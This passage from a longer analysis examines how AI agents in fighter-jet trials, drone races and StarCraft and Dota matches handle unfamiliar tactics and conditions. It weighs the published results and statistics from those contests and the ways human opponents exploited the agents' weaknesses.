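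If the account is accurate, a pilot's new tactic worked for one session. Agents would adapt more slowly in war, because an aircraft that is shot down loses its record of the fight unless it has already transmitted the data, and developers then have to retrain the policy and load it onto other aircraft. The Chinese brigade's pilots also benefited, according to PLA Daily, which said the agent forced them to develop more innovative tactics. Regular fights would therefore broaden the experience of both sides.

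### Dogfights in real aircraft

After the 2020 match, DARPA (2020) announced that its air combat programme would move from simulation to real aircraft and measure how far pilots trusted the algorithms. The programme used the X-62A, a modified F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes the X-62A's first fights against human pilots in ordinary F-16s, in 2023. Testers began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off but never needed to during the dogfights.

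The Air Force did not publish a score for these dogfights. Accounts of them usually cite 21 test flights, but that figure covers all the project's flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Most were probably not dogfights, since *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reports that the first dogfight took place in September 2023. The team also changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the project, so a full list of results would have described a system that changed from one flight to the next.

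The testers mainly wanted to establish that a learned policy could fly safely near another aircraft. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that dogfighting was a way to start testing AI in the air, and that people who see only an aircraft that can dogfight are missing the point. Safety also affected the tactics. Under the 2020 damage rule, a head-on attack that breaks off at 2,000 feet would do only 16% of the damage of one that continues to 500 feet. The head-on attack that beat Banger would therefore have been worth much less in these flights, whichever side used it.

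In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat of the X-62A during mock combat with an F-16, without live rounds. He started the automation with a button on his stick, and the agent then manoeuvred for a position from which the aircraft could have used a short-range missile or its gun. The opponent was a pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience. DefenseScoop's *Air Force’s Kendall* (2024) quotes Kendall a few days later calling it "roughly an even fight". He expected the agent to do better against a less experienced pilot.

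Kendall based his verdict on ten or a dozen set situations, which he divided among three versions of the agent. Each version therefore had about four, fewer than Banger had. He also described the contest as flying the best possible path through the air, which tests precision more than invention. His account doesn't show whether the F-16 pilot tried anything unusual or was allowed to.

Copp, who was at the base for the flight, reports a stronger claim, that some versions of the agent were already beating human pilots, but she gives no numbers. Her account and Kendall's can both be right, since different versions met different pilots, but neither shows much about how the agents handled new tactics. Her more useful detail is that engineers fed the results of each flight back into the simulator, where the agents trained on them, so a tactic that worked against the X-62A one month might have been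 in its training by the next.

More recent American flights have tested sensors and aircraft more than tactics. In the 27 intercepts of April 2026, the T-38 was only a target. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) mentions no weapons and gives the number of intercepts the agent completed but not the number it attempted. A second set of tests that month checked rules meant to keep an agent within limits set by its operators.

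In July 2026 DARPA announced that an AI agent had flown one of the standard F-16s converted under the VENOM programme. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can take control with a switch. The flights tested the conversion, so DARPA named no opponent and gave no combat results. The next step is combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side, where an unexpected tactic could involve more than one opponent at once.

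### The Gripen flights

Swedish tests have come closer to measuring how an agent copes with change. On 28 May and 3 June 2025, Saab flew a Gripen E controlled by Helsing's agent Centaur against a Gripen flown by a human crew. Helsing (2025) says that Centaur learned by self-play and went from first idea to live flight in less than six months. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled when to fire, but its pilot decided whether to shoot, and a safety pilot could take back control at any time.

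The weapons in the Gripen tests were simulated, and an airborne radar aircraft gave both sides targeting data, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). The testers varied the starting positions and withheld command-and-control data, which is a fair test of changed conditions but does not vary the opponent's behaviour.

Neither Helsing nor the press accounts give the number of engagements each side won or the tactics the other Gripen's crew used. The pilot might have fired a missile from too far away, as in the example at the start, or might have flown an agreed pattern. Helsing credits Centaur with human-level ability to control aircraft in complex missions, but the published facts neither support nor contradict the company's assessment of its own product.

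Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* reported that a later trial might put two AI-flown Gripens against two crewed ones in a simulated environment, according to Peter Nilsson, head of advanced programmes at Saab's aeronautics business. Two pilots have more ways to mislead an agent than one does, for example by using one aircraft as bait, so this trial would better test the AI against unfamiliar strategy than another flight with new starting positions.

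By November 2026 Saab had flown agents of its own on the Gripen E, again beyond visual range. Airforce Technology's report on the announcement mentions no opponent, weapons or results. NewsInfo.Ru's *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций*, which draws on the trade magazine FlightGlobal, adds that Saab tests its agents in simulation under difficult conditions, including interference, before flying them. It also reports that the agent practised suppressing enemy air defences. These conditions are more varied than a simple one-against-one fight, but without results we can't tell how much the agent's performance drops when conditions change.

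### What simulated flight hours measure

Makers often describe an agent's experience in hours or years. Antoine Bordes of Helsing told reporters that Centaur had flown the equivalent of around 50 pilot years in a few hours of computing before its third flight. That is about 438,000 hours if a pilot year means a year of continuous flight, but 10,000 if it means the flying one pilot does in a year, say 200 hours.

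UA.News' *Saab unveils AI agents for future aviation projects* and Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen* both report Nilsson saying that a one-hour simulated exercise on Saab's current computing system could produce the equivalent of a billion hours of human flying, compared with the millions of simulated hours in Saab's November announcement. A billion hours is the combined experience of 400,000 pilots with 2,500 hours each. Nilsson was describing what the computers could do, not how much the agent on the Gripen had practised.

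The best-known figure from 2020, 4 billion dogfights flown by Heron's agent, is probably a mistake. *AI Versus Ace* reports that figure and equates it to roughly 12 years of combat experience. Twelve years is about 379 million seconds, so each dogfight would have lasted less than a tenth of a second. Someone probably counted control decisions as fights, since the agent moved its controls ten times a second and would have made 3.8 billion decisions in 12 years. A fight could last at most five minutes, so 12 years would hold at least 1.26 million fights, which is still far more than any pilot will ever fly.

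If Heron had divided those 1.26 million fights equally among the 102 opponents in its league, the agent would have met each one about 12,000 times. Doubling the training would double that number, but the agent would still have no practice against a style that none of the 102 uses.

More training hours help an agent with rare situations. If a position comes up once in a million fights, an agent has about a 10% chance of meeting it in 100,000 fights and is almost certain to meet it in 10 million. But if the simulator or the opponents never produce the position, the agent will never meet it, however long it trains. To judge how an agent will handle new tactics, a buyer would need to know how many kinds of opponent it fought, how they differed and which tactics the simulator ruled out. Experiments in other settings have measured the effect of training against a wider range of opponents and tactics.

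Real flights can also show what the simulator left out. Gray told Copp that until an agent flies, "it's all guesswork". A few dozen flights may provide more information about these gaps than another million simulated hours, but they are too few to reveal many weaknesses in tactics.

### What pilots and officials expect from improvisation

Lee made the clearest case for the pilot after the 2020 match. He told Sandboxx News that an opponent can always do something unexpected, and the pilot then has to find a creative solution. Training fights start from standard positions, but a real one can begin in any direction and at any altitude. His argument is a good reason to doubt results from five neutral starts, but it less clearly favours humans. In 2020 the agent did something unexpected, and the pilot needed most of the match to find even a partial answer.

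Kendall argued the opposite. He said machines don't get tired or scared and can cope with more information, while a pilot in a complicated fight becomes overloaded and falls back on a few things and some basic skills. If he is right, many pilots will have little attention left for inventing anything when it would help most. But his argument concerns the amount of information, and an agent that can process a hundred familiar signals at once can still respond badly to one it has never seen, as the Amidar experiment showed on a small scale.

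People at Saab have taken both positions. Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and the company's chief innovation officer, has flown with Centaur. He told Breaking Defense that it was no longer a given that a pilot would beat an AI-supported fighter, and that some pilots still had a chance but "that will change fast". He is well placed to judge how the agent flies, but Saab hopes to sell the technology and has published no results that would let others check his forecast. Nilsson has been more careful about Saab's own agents. He said in Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* that the company needs to understand how they behave under uncertainty, pressure and changing context. Dagens PS, which quotes him from Breaking Defense, describes the harder problem as turning successful flights into a reliable capability that stays relevant over time.

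Some officials expect to use both pilots and AI agents. Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business, told TWZ that the pilot will remain the commander and that an agent would free up a lot of brain power for other things. The pilot could improvise the plan while the agent carries it out. This would use the pilot's inventiveness without requiring the pilot to match the agent's aim. But the pilot's orders might fall outside what the agent was trained on, so the combination needs testing too.

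Heron's Bell said that trust comes instead from success, and that at some point "you know that it works", because the agent was superior in all the ways its developers tested it. That is reasonable for the conditions they tested, but the poker programs in the previous section had also done well in every match before someone built an opponent to search for their flaws.

None of the contests and flights described here gave pilots time for such a search. The Stratego champion Niemeijer had weeks to prepare between games, while Banger had four fights. Pope and colleagues mention practice fights against expert pilots while they were developing their agent, but those helped the developers, who could retrain the policy afterwards. General James Holmes, who led the Air Force's Air Combat Command in 2020, wanted to try agents first in the squadrons that play the enemy in training. If the developers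 left a policy unchanged there for a few months, pilots could look for its weaknesses together and share what they found.

A trial of this kind need not be expensive. Pilots could fight an agent that is no longer learning 200 times in a simulator, spend some weeks studying recordings and trying out ideas, and then fight it 200 more times. A rise in their win rate from 5% to 15% would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If each fight lasted no more than five minutes, the 400 scored fights would take at most about 33 hours. To test whether the pilots' tactics worked because they were new to the agent, the testers could then train a copy of it against those tactics and have the same pilots use them against the copy.

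## AI drones against human racing champions

Drone races have produced fuller public results than the fighter flights. The racers often meet several times, and both sides fly the same kind of aircraft. No simulator fully reproduces real flight conditions, because at racing speed the airflow around a small drone is hard to model and the camera images blur. A race therefore tests how well a trained policy flies when physical conditions differ from its training, and whether it can continue after something goes wrong.

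The human pilots steer from the ground by *first-person view* (FPV), wearing goggles that show live video from a camera on the drone. The track is a series of square gates that every drone has to fly through in order.

In a race, the other drone poses few tactical problems because it carries no weapon and its next gate is known in advance. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a race between two drones is largely decided by lap time, since an AI drone that takes the lead has almost no risk of hitting its only opponent. Races are therefore better evidence of how AI pilots handle unfamiliar physical conditions than of how they handle unfamiliar strategy.

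### Swift

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first AI drone to race at the level of human champions. Swift estimates its position, speed and orientation by comparing the gates in its camera image with a map of the track and combining the result with data from a motion sensor. The policy, a small neural network, turns that estimate into thrust and rotation commands. It learned in a simulator, with rewards for approaching the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view, which makes the position estimate more accurate.

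A policy trained only in a simulator performs poorly on a real drone unless someone corrects for the differences between simulation and reality. The team therefore flew the drone around the real track while motion-capture cameras recorded its exact position. Comparing these recordings with the drone's own readings revealed its sensor errors, and comparing them with the simulator's predictions revealed errors in the simulated physics. The sensor errors were largely random, so the team modelled them statistically. The physics errors were mostly repeatable, so the simulator could correct for them using the most similar recorded moments. The policy then continued training in the corrected simulator.

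These corrections applied to one drone, one set of sensors and one track, so the developers had removed much of the physical novelty before the races began. The human pilots had a week to practise on the track, so both sides knew it.

Each race was three laps of a 75-metre circuit. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League champion; 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta, twice winner of the MultiGP world cup; and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, three times Swiss champion. Its overall record was 15 wins and 10 losses. If Swift and its opponents were equally good, Swift would do at least this well about 21% of the time, so the record is only weak evidence that Swift was the better racer. Swift did set the fastest race time, by half a second.

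Of Swift's ten losses, only two happened because it was slower. It lost four by hitting a gate and four by hitting the other drone, which it could not detect. Some of its speed came from quick reactions. It responded to what it sensed in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and left the starting podium 120 milliseconds before them. The pilots' camera, however, refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

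Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a pilot with a clear lead can slow down to reduce the risk of a crash. Swift always flew for the fastest expected time, so it may have risked too much when it was ahead and too little when it was behind.

Kaufmann and colleagues also describe two human strengths in handling novelty. Human pilots can crash at full speed and still finish the race if the drone works. They can also cope with changes in lighting that make the track look very different. Swift's sensor system relied on the track looking as it had in training, and could fail if it didn't. The researchers suggest training it in more varied conditions to fix this. They had not trained Swift to recover from a crash, so its races can't show whether a drone could learn to.

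### MonoRace

In April 2025 an AI drone beat human champions under conditions its developers did not control. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and the Drone Champions League supplied the drones, built the track and banned all external tracking. A team at Delft University of Technology built the winning system. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), published in Science Robotics on 14 October 2026, describes it.

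Popular Science dates the race to November 2025, but Bahnam and colleagues give 11 and 12 April. KAIST (2026), the Korean university whose students came third, also gives 12 April. TU Delft's website gives "Saturday, April 14", which must be a mistake, since the 14th was a Monday.

MonoRace uses one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor. One neural network marks the gates in each image, and software works out the drone's position from their corners. A second network, with three layers of 64 neurons, converts that position and the drone's motion into commands for the four motors 500 times a second. Swift's policy had set only thrust and rotation, which a conventional controller then converted into commands for the individual motors.

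The track was not new to MonoRace's policy. Bahnam and colleagues describe a map of the gates that the drone used to work out its position, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* states that MonoRace had no preloaded map of the course. The team also trained several networks during the competition, and the faster ones were less reliable. The unfamiliar elements were physical: a drone built by someone else, a hall the team could not measure precisely, and faults that appeared only at full speed.

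Other teams had more trouble with those elements. According to Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition*, a University of Illinois team found that sensor delays varied too much on the drone the organisers supplied. "Robotics breaks when physics changes," said Mitra, who spoke for the team. In the individual time trial, the system described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reached a top speed of 43.2 km/h. MonoRace reached about 100 km/h on the same track, so one AI drone's results are a poor guide to another's performance.

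The Delft drone raced three former world champions in a knockout, with one two-lap race per round. It won the first two races in official times of 17.18 and 16.59 seconds. The results list no finishing time for its opponent in either race, and none for either drone in the final. Two pilots had won their opening races in about 23 and 24 seconds, after the AI drones they faced failed to finish. Three races are too few to show how often the Delft drone would beat these pilots, but it was much faster than any pilot who finished.

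The best evidence on physical novelty comes from unplanned faults. The camera cable sometimes touched other parts during hard manoeuvres, and the interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone completed the full track with half its images corrupted. Spider's Web's *Dron pokonał mistrzów świata. Nie potrzebował nawet GPS-u* (2026) repeats this result from the published paper. With 75% corrupted, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable image and passed one gate before hitting the next. It crashed when the camera failed completely.

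MonoRace could do this because its developers built in several ways to reject bad measurements. The image network ignores the corrupted parts of a picture, and the software discards gate corners that don't fit the drone's estimated position. The motion sensor updates that estimate between good images. These safeguards work without identifying what is wrong with the camera.

The developers dealt with a second fault only after it had caused crashes. In the hardest turns, forces and vibration exceeded the motion sensor's 16 g limit and made its readings wildly wrong. The team added a check that compares each reading with the acceleration predicted by a mathematical model of the drone, and uses the prediction if the two differ too much. Without this check, the network that won the time trial had crashed in two of its four flights. With it, the network completed all three flights, although a drone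 that still crashed half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of doing the same. The engineers, rather than the AI, adapted to the problem, and they had time to study the crashes between flights.

The policy also handled some physical conditions beyond those its developers had planned for. They had trained it with domain randomisation, changing the simulated drone's properties between practice flights. In the fastest lap, the drone flew stably even though some measured forces and motor speeds differed from the simulator's standard values by more than 30%. But the simulated crash rates predicted the real ones poorly, because the simulator left out errors in the drone's vision.

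Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that the vision system relies heavily on rectangular gates, and say that humans adapt easily to other shapes without training. Nobody tested this in Abu Dhabi, though a race with a few round gates, announced that morning, would have been a simple test.

### The January 2026 final

The human side won the following season. In Abu Dhabi on 21 and 22 January 2026, TII Racing, the city's Technology Innovation Institute's team, flew the fastest AI lap in 12.032 seconds, 0.8 seconds ahead of Delft. *On Your Own* (2026), a paper on the team's racing system, claims the system can match professional pilots even in a hall without external tracking. TII's drone then met Minchan Kim, a South Korean world champion, in a best-of-nine final.

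Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Kim flew the opening races patiently. He often let the AI drone lead while he kept to clean, controlled lines, and he benefited when it crashed. The AI drone then flew faster laps, and the score was 4–4 after eight races.

In the last race the AI drone hit a gate and could not continue, so Kim won 5–4. According to the organisers' press release, Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), Kim was leading at the time. The newspaper instead reported that he had started harder than before but was keeping his distance behind the AI drone to avoid its turbulence, in which case he needed the crash to win. If he was leading, he may have been winning on speed as well. A 5–4 score is very weak evidence of who would win a rematch.

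Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher at the institute, said the difference between the two sides was the ability to recover. Kim had fallen and started flying again during the event, but Al Shehhi told Khaleej Times that "even if we crash, we cannot recover." Kaufmann and colleagues had observed the same difference, so human pilots had this advantage over AI drones from two teams.

The ability to recover from a collision is a real advantage for human racers, but it is of limited use to a fighter pilot. A racing drone can hit a gate or the floor and still fly, while a fighter that hits something at speed is usually lost. The nearest equivalents in air combat are regaining control after a bad manoeuvre and flying on with damage, and races don't test either at the scale of a fighter. The ASGARD experiments also suggested that poor recovery is partly due to an AI system's design.

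Al Shehhi also said that lighting the drone has not trained for can affect its camera, and that another drone flying close by can disturb its sensors and make it lose control. The team trains its models with disturbances, she said, but sometimes discovers a problem only after a real race. Kim said that he too sometimes got "really dirty air", or turbulence, from the other drones and had to calm himself down, and that seeing the AI drone in front of his camera made him nervous. He still won, but without a count of how often each side lost control in turbulence, we can't tell which handled it better.

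### When other drones are the novelty

In races with several drones, each drone must also avoid the others. At the 2025 event, four AI drones raced at once. MonoRace took off first and was more than twice as fast as the slowest drones, so it had to overtake them on its second lap. It could not detect other drones, and it flew into one and finished third. In January 2026, four AI drones again raced together, and Khaleej Times reports that two of them clipped gates almost immediately and a third spiralled off course. Only one completed the track. Delft's team won the main multi-drone race at that event, according to Business Wire.

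Geles and colleagues measured the same weakness in simulation. When four copies of a policy that had trained alone raced together, they chose the same racing line, and there was a collision at the first gate 85% of the time. The researchers then trained four policies together. These policies avoided one another almost perfectly, but when each raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. Like the light-beam agents described earlier, the policies had learned habits that suited their training partners.

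League training made the policy much better at racing unfamiliar opponents. The team trained it against its own earlier versions and against policies from other training methods. Over 64,000 simulated races with four drones, it completed more of the course than any of the alternatives, and its average lap took 4.96 seconds, only 0.03 seconds longer than the average for policies trained alone. With eight drones on the track, twice as many as in training, there were still many crashes, and average completion fell to 56%.

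The team also raced this policy on real drones against Schaepper, one of the champions who had faced Swift. He completed all ten of his solo time trials. In five races against one AI drone, he completed 53% of the distance on average before crashing, while the AI drone finished all five. In four races against three AI drones, he averaged 58% and the AI drones averaged 92%. He placed ahead of an AI drone in only one race, when two of them collided and he came second. Geles and colleagues noticed that he was usually behind and took growing risks to catch up.

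This result reverses the earlier pattern, in which other aircraft caused trouble mainly for the AI drones. But the comparison was uneven, because motion-capture cameras gave the AI drones their own exact position and those of all their rivals, while Schaepper had only his video. Kaufmann and colleagues had called such comparisons unfair for that reason. The races show how well a policy can handle other aircraft when it knows exactly where they are, but not how much of that ability it would keep with only a single blurred camera image.

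### Waiting, blocking and chasing

Kim and Schaepper both raced a faster AI drone. Schaepper chased it and crashed, while Kim began by waiting for his opponent to crash. Waiting is a tactic, but it can work against any fast, unreliable opponent, even if the tactic is not new to the AI.

Flying slowly enough to finish every race can beat an AI drone that is always faster, but only in races where the drone crashes. If the drone crashes in half the races, the pilot wins half of all best-of-nine matches. If it crashes in one race in ten, the pilot wins fewer than one match in a thousand. Developers can also give up some speed for safety. The most reliable of Delft's networks completed 88% of its 43 flights, with a best time of about 23 seconds, but the team raced its fastest network against the champions.

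Other tactics would more directly exploit what a policy has not learned. In Swift's races, if both drones crashed, the one further along the track won. A pilot in the lead could therefore have gained by causing a collision with Swift, which could not see him. Four of Swift's losses came from collisions with the opponent, but the figures don't show whether any pilot intended one. Al Shehhi's remarks suggest that a pilot could also fly close in front of an AI drone so that the disturbed air upsets its sensors. The newspaper reported that Kim stayed clear of the other drone's turbulence to protect his own drone. These tactics would probably work less well against a policy like that of Geles and colleagues, which learned to block opponents and to yield when overtaking was unsafe.

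No race so far has given pilots many attempts against one frozen policy to find a tactic that defeats it. The AI Grand Prix, a new competition run by the American defence company Anduril, can't provide such a test because it has no human pilots. Blasting News' *Anduril lancia l'AI Grand Prix* (2026) reported plans for three qualifying rounds from April and a final in Ohio in November 2026, in which teams use identical drones and compete only through their software. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes a Czech team that reached the last ten of what appears to be this race, in which each drone had a single camera.

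## StarCraft and Dota agents against players looking for weaknesses

No fighter or drone contest has given people a long time to search for an AI's weaknesses. The closest equivalents are in StarCraft II and Dota 2, where agents played thousands of games against professionals and the public between 2017 and 2019. Some players came back repeatedly, and one event's stated purpose was to find out whether unusual play could beat the agent. In most of these games the agent's policy was frozen, so it did not change while players looked for weaknesses. Both games also depend on working out what a hidden opponent is planning, so they test unfamiliar strategy much more directly than drone races do.

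### AlphaStar against two professionals

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, puts up buildings and commands an army in real time. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they must scout to see what the opponent is building. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the first agent to beat a top professional at the full game of StarCraft II. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained it on records of human games and then in a league of competing agents. In December 2018 AlphaStar won 5–0 against Dario Wünsch (TLO), who normally plays Zerg, and 5–0 against Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map, as in AlphaStar's training.

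These scores don't show how well a professional can exploit a fixed agent, because DeepMind drew a different agent from the league for each game. One favoured units called Disruptors and others favoured Stalkers, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft community site. What MaNa learned in one game may not have applied in the next.

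New tactics mainly surprised the humans. In a discussion of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, one reader recalled MaNa's explanation of two of his losses. In the first game, MaNa felt safe because a professional would never force their way up a ramp, but the agent did. In the fifth, the agent's strategy was so odd that he had no idea what was going on. TLO told DeepMind that the agent used strategies he had not thought of before.

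### The game MaNa won

MaNa played one more game live on 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind announced these results, and won. AlphaStar started stronger but then blundered, according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss*. AlphaStar's army was mostly Stalkers. MaNa scouted carefully and built up Immortals, which eventually overpowered them.

Meanwhile he kept harassing the agent with a warp prism, a flying transport that can drop troops among the enemy's buildings and lift them out again when defenders arrive. According to a reader's comment on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a single phoenix, a unit that can attack aircraft, would have destroyed the transport. AlphaStar instead followed it with three oracles, which fly but cannot shoot at anything in the air.

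AlphaStar's network keeps a memory of earlier events in a game, so even a frozen policy can respond differently to a second attack than to the first. But it can respond only in ways shaped by its training, which had apparently not taught it to build a phoenix in this situation. MaNa could therefore repeat the trick. Similarly, a pilot who noticed that an agent turned away from every long-range missile could keep exploiting that reaction as long as missiles remained.

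The Escapist's headline, *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision*, credited the player's inventiveness, but several other things had changed since December. The earlier agents received data on every visible unit on the map at once, while the January agent had to move a camera around the map, as human players do. DeepMind had also trained the January agent for only seven days. MaNa had five games' experience and a month to think about them.

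DeepMind estimated from an internal leaderboard that the January agent was almost as strong as one without the camera restriction, but a ranking among agents can miss a weakness that only humans exploit. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues later found, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, that the camera view reduces performance. A single game can't separate the effect of the camera restriction from that of a weakness that a human exploits.

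### Anonymous games on the public ladder

Later in 2019 DeepMind entered a new version of AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which matches players of similar skill. This version had to use the camera and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It had a separate policy for each race, and each policy played 30 games in the final test. Vinyals and colleagues report ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, and place AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe.

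That leaves roughly 180 players at or above its level. In the rating model used on Battle.net, the chance of winning depends on the difference in ratings:

chance of winning ≈ Φ((*r* − *s*)/568)

Here *r* is the agent's rating, *s* is the opponent's and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. TLO's rating in his own recent matches was about 6,334. By this formula, the Protoss agent would win about 46% of its games against a player with that rating, and the Zerg agent about 19%. AlphaStar was very strong, but the best professionals could beat it without a special trick.

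The formula assumes that opponents treat the agent like any other player, and DeepMind arranged the test so that they would. Players had agreed that they might face AlphaStar, but it used anonymous accounts. DeepMind stopped an earlier round of tests after 50 games because AlphaStar was no longer anonymous, and spread the final games over several accounts to keep it anonymous. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not measure how easily players could exploit AlphaStar if they faced it repeatedly. The Stratego agent DeepNash had a similar advantage in its online games.

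Some high-ranking players still beat AlphaStar easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, according to *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, in which Huang, Wu and colleagues studied the recordings DeepMind released. A cannon rush, in which a Protoss player quickly builds gun towers near the opponent's base, can fail if the opponent notices in time. Huang and colleagues think AlphaStar was vulnerable because it rarely scouted. It did not lose often, though. In games between Protoss players, it won 11 and lost 3 against opponents they class as amateurs.

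The cannon rush was already a known tactic. Agents in DeepMind's first league favoured it early on, then dropped it as they found better strategies. The developers of the later AlphaStar included a cannon rush among the strategies they used to check its robustness. AlphaStar probably met the tactic too rarely, or in too few variations, to learn a reliable defence. A pilot's equivalent might be an old manoeuvre that instructors stopped teaching because a competent opponent punishes it.

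The human players won these games with a trick they already knew, and they did not know they were facing an AI system. They had an edge, but it did not come from improvising against AI.

### OpenAI's Dota agents

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy's base. A typical game takes about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings.

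OpenAI's first Dota bot played a one-against-one version of the game. It beat the professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin at its debut at a tournament in 2017. OpenAI let other players try it at the same event, and some soon beat it with odd strategies. Two years later, OpenAI wrote that it had known the bot "would be exploitable through clever strategies".

Its successor for the full team game, OpenAI Five, used five copies of one network, each controlling a hero. OpenAI (2018) announced in June that the system had started to beat amateur teams and would try to beat professionals in August. At a public demonstration, it beat a team of audience volunteers within 14 minutes, according to OpenAI. But professional teams beat it at the world championship that August.

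*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a weakness that the agent had early in training. It looked for large group fights instead of accumulating resources. If the other team avoided early fights, the agent fell too far behind to recover and lost, often after more than 45 minutes. A professional team could exploit this habit. Later versions avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind.

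On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OG had tried to exploit the agent's weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. Speed was probably a small part of the agent's advantage, since it reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical person.

The rules limited how OG could surprise the agent. Only 17 of the game's 117 heroes were available, and the organisers removed items that let a player control several units at once. Irpan (2019), in a commentary on the match, calculates that 17 heroes allow 9,801,792 ways to make up the two teams; 117 heroes would allow about 4.5 × 10¹⁶. He explains that the 2018 version chose its heroes by estimating its chances of winning with every combination, which is possible only because there are so few. Picking one of the hundred excluded heroes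 would have been the simplest way for OG to take the agent outside its training, as unfamiliar bet sizes did with the poker program described earlier.

### The public arena

Beating one team doesn't show how an agent copes with other tactics, so Berner and colleagues opened OpenAI Five to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019. They wanted to see whether "creative or out-of-distribution play" could consistently exploit it. 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. The agent won 7,215 of them (99.4%), and 29 teams won the other 42.

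The published win rate slightly overstates the agent's performance. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost, some of them right after an unfavourable choice of heroes, and Berner and colleagues counted these as wins for the agent. Without the abandoned games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. The total number of games also overstates how thoroughly players searched for weaknesses, because the average team played only 2.3 games, hardly enough to form an idea about the opponent and test it.

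According to GamesBeat, 459 games passed before a human team won. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2* identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and says the game took them 45 minutes. It also mentions allegations of cheating. If human teams had won at their overall average rate from the start, the chance of no wins in the first 459 games would have been about 7%. This is weak evidence that the challengers improved or that better teams arrived later.

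GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win had won 24% of their games. This is weak evidence that they knew how to beat the agent, because counting only teams that won selects for luck. The figure implies that these 29 teams played about 175 games, or about six each, and a team that wins just one game in six has a win rate of 17%.

One team did much better, winning ten games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Luck can't explain this, because a team with the average 0.6% chance of winning each game would have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of winning ten times in 100 games. The team either had found a weakness it could use repeatedly or was very good, and we can't tell which from the score.

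Engadget adds that three other teams won three games in a row, but with at least one win for each of the remaining 25 teams, that would make at least 44 wins (10 + 9 + 25), not 42. The total would be right if the three teams included the one with ten wins and the remaining 26 teams won once each (10 + 3 + 3 + 26 = 42). In any case, the 28 winning teams other than the one with ten wins had only 32 wins between them, so at least 24 of them won exactly once.

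Most of the winners therefore provide no evidence of a repeatable weakness, since a strong agent can lose one finished game in a hundred through bad luck. Even the ten wins may have come against more than one version of the agent, because OpenAI kept training it until 22 April, the day after the arena closed.

OpenAI Five beat nearly every human team in the arena, but it could be beaten far more often than those teams managed. After the arena closed, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch for two months, with about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. The new agent won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. OpenAI had not designed it to exploit OpenAI Five, so it was probably a better player overall.

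### Professionals against ROA-Star

Most later StarCraft agents have been tested less against people. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an agent that played competitively against Master and Grandmaster players, the top two leagues, using much less computing power than AlphaStar. Another agent, StarCraft Commander, matched professionals in 2021, but Huang and colleagues note that it had no limit on its number of actions and took far more than people can.

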